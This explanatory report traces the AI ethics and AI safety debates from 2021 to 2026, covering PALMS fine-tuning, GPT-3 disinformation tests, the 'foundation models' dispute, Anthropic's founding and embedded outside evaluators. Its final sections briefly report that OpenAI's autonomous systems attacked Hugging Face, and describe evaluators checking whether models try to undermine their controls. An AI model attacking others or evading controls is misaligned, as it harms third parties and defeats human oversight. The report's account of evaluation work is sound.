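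Solaiman and Dennison (2021) described OpenAI's method in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive categories, including health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. On human appearance, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Seventy were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed categories where the model had done badly. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 by briefly continuing its training on this small set of answers.

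Any well-written text might improve a model, so they also trained a control version on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They asked every model 40 new questions, collected three answers to each, and repeated the experiment at eight model sizes. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen positions, without knowing which model had written it. Software scored the same answers for toxicity.

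At every size, the retrained models got higher ratings and lower toxicity scores than the originals, and the largest model improved most. The control models' toxicity scores fell between the two. On 18 tests of other skills, mostly arithmetic, the largest retrained model stayed within 1 percent of the original's accuracy on 12 and within 3 percent on the rest.

Solaiman and Dennison also looked at the words the models most often used to describe different groups. For Black people, the original models used words such as "Monster" and "Thug", while the retrained ones used "All American" or "Political". But retraining introduced some odd new associations, such as "Tomboy" for women and "Heterosexual" for Muslims, and smaller retrained models still linked Muslims with terrorism.

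The results show that a company can cheaply steer a model toward positions it has chosen, but not that the model became fair, because the raters were checking agreement with OpenAI's positions. Solaiman and Dennison, who thanked Gebru for feedback on an earlier version, acknowledged that their positions reflected an American viewpoint and that "nearly any position could theoretically be supported" by the same method. That would include racist positions. They tested only American English, with a few dozen questions aimed at known weaknesses.

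Critics also doubted the tools used to measure toxicity. Tech Newsday's *Researchers Try To Find Solutions To Racist Text-based AI* (2021), another summary of Johnson's story, reports that attempts to make models less toxic can hurt marginalized people, partly because the people who label toxic text misjudge language that differs from white people's. OpenAI's toxicity software had a similar bias against African American English, which is one reason Solaiman and Dennison added human raters. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) calls the heavy human involvement good progress but costly, and argues that the values of the engineers, writers and raters also need attention.

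Johnson also reported that researchers interviewed 12 Microsoft employees who were putting language technology into products and found that the employees had done little or no planning for what might go wrong.

Training on human judgments has since become routine. By 2022 Google and its sister company DeepMind were tuning models with small groups of paid raters, and OpenAI was using people's feedback to train models to follow instructions. These methods affect much more than toxicity, so the choice of raters and their instructions now influences nearly everything a chatbot writes.

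### Could GPT-3 fool people?

Fixing accidental harm doesn't stop people from deliberately producing harmful text. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) spent six months testing whether GPT-3 could help with six disinformation tasks. GPT-3 was excellent at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It could expand a headline into a story and rewrite a news article with a new slant, though the test of rewriting was small. It easily imitated the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers couldn't tell how potential followers would respond.

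For the last two tasks, people worked with the model. They could produce credible messages aimed at particular religious or racial groups within minutes, although GPT-3 tended to use stereotypes and racist language. In the persuasion test, the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected.

Wired claimed in its headline that AI could write disinformation "and dupe human readers", and CSET repeated the headline in its notice about the article, *AI Can Write Disinformation Now and Dupe Human Readers*. The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) accepted the research but attacked the headline, because people had to pick out the good messages. The objection was fair, and CSET itself had presented GPT-3 as a tool for skilled operators.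 Persuading people is also different from duping them, since a message against sanctions can persuade without containing anything false.

But The Next Web exaggerated in the other direction. It called GPT-3 a "gibberish-generator" and its longer articles practically useless for deception, while CSET found the model reasonably good at rewriting news. The Next Web also argued that propagandists had no immediate use for such systems, because people could write better lies more cheaply. That argument no longer holds, since today's models write coherent articles without anyone choosing among drafts. CSET's advice to go after the fake accounts that spread generated text, because the text itself is so hard to recognize, has lasted better.

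### The quarrel over "foundation models"

In August 2021, researchers at Stanford published a long report on what they called foundation models and launched a center to study them. Will Knight covered the reaction in a September story for Wired. Stanford HAI records the story on the university's site under the title *A Stanford Proposal Over AI's Foundations Ignites Debate*.

Bommasani and Liang's *Reflections on Foundation Models* defines a foundation model as one "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to many tasks. Percy Liang led the center, which argued that many applications were coming to depend on the same few models. Making one of these models less biased benefits everything that uses it, but a single flaw can also spread to many products. Few universities could afford to train such models, and the center wanted academics to have more say in how companies built them. "Large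 language model" was too narrow a name because some of these systems worked with images, code or proteins. The center's members debated for weeks and held a tournament of candidate names before settling on "foundation".

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the center's workshop that the term was "horribly wrong". He called the models "castles in the air" because their language had no connection to the physical world, according to *Stanford's Proposal Over AI's 'Foundations' Creates Controversy* (ellithligraw, 2021), a summary of Knight's story on the discussion site Slashdot. Malik (2021) was more measured in *Response on "Foundation Models"*. He liked the idea of training a general model and adapting it, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014. He rejected the suggestion that language models could be a template for all AI research, but allowed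 that Stanford might not have meant anything so strong. He believed intelligence develops as a body senses and acts in the world, as it does in babies. He also thought AI researchers tended to invest too much in whatever was working, and he wanted universities to "let a thousand flowers bloom".

Other researchers shared Malik's skepticism. Stanford CRFM's *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), a commentary on the center's site, described the reaction among AI researchers as decidedly mixed. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Wired that there was no clear path from these models to more general AI. Bender, whose argument about form and meaning resembles Malik's, worried that the idea reflected industry's preference for data-heavy methods while important neighboring fields were "just starved for funding".

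Bommasani and Liang agreed with Malik that grounding mattered, but denied that foundation models had to lack it. They pointed to CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos and transcripts of their speech. They also cited PIGLeT, which combined a language model with a model of how physical objects behave, and which Johnson had also covered in June. They defended the name by saying that a foundation is only the unfinished base of something and can be shaky. They had never claimed that these models were the foundation of AI as a whole.

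Their answer on grounding was good, and the leading models now routinely handle images as well as text. Malik was right to stress perception, which is still a weak point. Models misread images in Kelly and colleagues' 2026 test of easy questions. But he also wrote that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings, and their successors now solve research problems in mathematics and write much of the software at leading AI companies. They learned to do this without anything like a baby's physical experience. The name has also stuck, and now appears in the title of the yearly transparency index.

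Bommasani and Liang answered Bender's complaint less convincingly. They wrote that attention to foundation models "need not displace" other research, and that members of the center also worked on unrelated or even contradictory ideas. That may be true of the center, but it doesn't help a linguistics department competing for a grant. The models' later success doesn't settle the matter either, since it gives funders even more reason to back the approach that is already winning.

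## How did Anthropic's founding fit the split between AI ethics and AI safety?

Gebru left Google in December 2020, and most founders of the AI company Anthropic left OpenAI that month or the next. Gebru and Anthropic's founders all worried about large language models. Gebru worked in AI ethics, which here means work on bias, labor, accountability and other social harms of AI. Several of Anthropic's founders came from AI safety, which aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable, including to guard against catastrophic risk. Anthropic's founders raised money to build ever larger models, although Gebru and her co-authors had asked whether anyone should.

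### The launch

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the company. Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* reported that the sum was 6.5 times the average for this type of funding round.

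Anthropic planned to develop large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". That meant making large models more reliable, finding ways to see why a model gives a particular answer, and using more human feedback in training and deployment. Dario Amodei expected to focus on research for now.

AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) named Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, among the new staff. Only one publicly listed employee had not worked at OpenAI. Anthropic registered in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must tell its stockholders every other year that it is working for the public benefit. AI Business pointed out that nobody audits or certifies this.

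Searches found no 2021 Wired story about Anthropic's founding, but they returned no pages from Wired's site at all, so the magazine may well have covered it.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

Waters and Kruppa (2021) reported in the Financial Times article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* that Anthropic's founders had disagreed with OpenAI about its direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. AI Business called OpenAI "something of a Microsoft vassal" because it used Microsoft's supercomputer and licensed its technology exclusively to Microsoft. Much later, Fortune reported that the founders had left partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much.

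Dario Amodei gave a different account, without mentioning Microsoft, in a July 2023 interview that appears in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said a group at OpenAI believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues did. They thought models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers added computing power. They also thought computing power alone would not give a model good values, so developers needed to work on "alignment or safety" too.

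These accounts are compatible, because people who want more work on safety will probably object when commercial products take priority. But Amodei's version suggests that the founders did not think OpenAI's models were too big. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 with all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, which Microsoft was supplying as part of its investment. Some colleagues wanted to increase the size more gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and not release it immediately. Anthropic later raised billions from Google and Amazon, so its founders had no lasting objection to money from large technology companies either.

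People who knew OpenAI have also argued about how much of its safety staff left. When Anthropic's founders departed, OpenAI's main team for alignment, or making models act as people intend, had seven members, not counting those who studied models' inner workings. None of the seven went to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI when the argument took place. But this count leaves out three senior people who did go to Anthropic: Dario Amodei, who had built and led several safety teams; Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety and policy; and Chris Olah, who had led the team studying models' inner workings. Several members of the policy team went too.

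### The same trend, opposite conclusions

"Stochastic Parrots" cites "AI & Compute", Amodei's work on the growth of computing power in AI, which Anthropic listed among its team's achievements. Both camps had noticed early how quickly models were growing. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors saw this as a reason to stop and weigh the costs. Amodei wanted to study safety on the most capable models, and told Hao in 2019 that he needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values".

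One objection is that such research helps create the systems it is supposed to make safe. At least one critic who shares the fear of catastrophe has argued that Amodei's circle sped up the whole field, and that Gebru's paper was closer to what a careful safety researcher would write. Amodei's group had expected another company to build similar models soon anyway. The evidence for that expectation is mixed. Google soon trained the larger Switch-C, but according to Hao, its leaders did not pool their resources for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them.

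The camps also worried about different harms. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gebru repeated the main warnings of "Stochastic Parrots" and said companies were racing to build larger models "for no reason". She objected to calling the models intelligent because it let companies avoid "their responsibility to build safe systems". In 2023, Amodei listed bias and misinformation first and called them short-term risks. He expected that within a few years people would be able to misuse models that knew a lot of science. Later, he thought, systems that act on their own might become hard to stop and, at the extreme, threaten humanity's existence. He put the chance that things would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%".

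Amodei accepted that the harms Gebru described were real, but he treated them as the first and mildest stage of something worse. This affected what each wanted from governments. Amodei advised them to work out where AI would be in two years rather than regulate "what's happening now", since good rules would take about two years to write. He also wanted better ways to measure what models could do. Gebru wanted a law that would slow companies down and make them prove they had assessed their products' effects.

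She came to this view after trying gentler remedies. She and her colleagues had proposed "datasheets" to describe datasets and "model cards" to record how developers had tested a model. But she concluded that no company would choose to hire five people instead of one, or spend three years on a product instead of a month, to do this documentation properly. Managers also had a reason not to look for problems, because they would then have to fix them. She compared this to a drug company that avoids testing for side effects.

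Anthropic's best-known early remedy was a training method called "constitutional AI". Its researchers write a set of principles, use one copy of the model to check another copy's answers against them, and then train the model to follow them more closely. Amodei said this was more transparent than training on the combined preferences of thousands of raters, because anyone can read the principles. That is a real advantage, but the company still chooses the principles, as OpenAI did when it retrained GPT-3.

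Anthropic and Gebru's institute also had different funders. Anthropic's investors included Tallinn and Moskovitz, who were prominent donors to research on catastrophic risks. Gebru told The Markup that AI research usually depended on the military or large technology companies, and she set up her institute with foundation funding to be "as independent as one can be".

### When the quarrel became open

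In 2021 there was little open fighting between AI ethics and AI safety. Anthropic did not mention extinction or the ethics researchers in its launch announcement, and AI Business reported that the company thought it important to study AI's effects on society. Tech Brew explained Anthropic's goals by pointing to the harmful biases that models like GPT-3 absorb from the internet. Gebru had also given OpenAI feedback on its retraining study. The people who forced her out of Google were managers, not safety researchers worried about catastrophe.

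Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the underlying complaint back to a 2016 Nature article by Crawford and Calo. Gebru stated it much more directly in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, published on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters prioritize preventing catastrophes. Gebru argued that its influence on AI research was feeding a race to build harmful systems. One commenter sympathetic to the movement thought she was wrong to see investors' financial interests behind safety research, but still wanted to explore how much of her agenda was achievable.

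The quarrel became much louder in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A Nature editorial soon urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American. Describing the events of 2020 and 2021 as a battle between ethics and safety partly projects this later dispute onto them.

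Some writers on the safety side answered the critics. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the Nature editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to keep studying extinction, but it doesn't determine how much money or attention the subject deserves.

Others tried to connect the fields. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle through their effects on society and politics. If so, reducing a present harm may also reduce a catastrophic risk. The argument is sensible, but it may not satisfy ethics researchers who think present harms matter enough on their own.

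### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter, with some differences between the studies.

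The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to mean anything. Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

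This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the complaint that ethics researchers usually make, because a participant can rate every risk highly, while a foundation has to divide a fixed budget and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes's statement to the University of Zurich was also more careful than her paper's title. She said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

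Warnings of catastrophe are not very effective at getting people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers take extinction seriously, but they recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create public demand for regulation. If campaigners follow this advice, worry about catastrophe could bring more attention to present harms, although jobs and children are not the same concerns as biased training data.

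Experts' worries don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each got 21.6 percent. The top choice got about twice the 12.5 percent that each risk would have got if everyone had chosen at random. These totals don't show whether individual experts chose concerns from both camps.

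*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' common claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made more people worry about extinction. The paper concedes that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

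Critics have since focused more on who benefits from proposed rules. "What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?" (2026) argues that strict licensing and costly compliance could protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, depending on how governments design the rules. It also argues that presenting AI as an unprecedented threat gives industry insiders more authority than democratic debate. The companies' recent agreements with outside evaluators are more relevant to that claim than a survey of newspaper readers, which couldn't test it. The agreements show who gets to examine the models and what those people can tell the public.

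### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger assessment by outsiders. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

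Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, where Mitchell works. Irene Solaiman, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2021 retraining study and is now Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reported how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic exercised its right to remove information and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

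Gebru had much less when Google refused to tell her who objected to her paper. Still, METR said that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations. Readers can't judge which interpretation is best, so they have to rely on METR.

In September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, Altman had also promised employee-like access at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that would work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

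Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions for publishing two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

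Transluce has only six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

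OpenAI focused these first assessments on alignment and safeguards. None of the four organizations is assigned to examine bias, working conditions or energy use, so safety researchers have gained access to a leading company that ethics researchers still lack. This fits the complaint about distraction better than anything in the survey experiments does. It doesn't prove the complaint, though, because OpenAI might have given nobody access if people had not been worried about catastrophe.

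Safety researchers have their own objections. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time".
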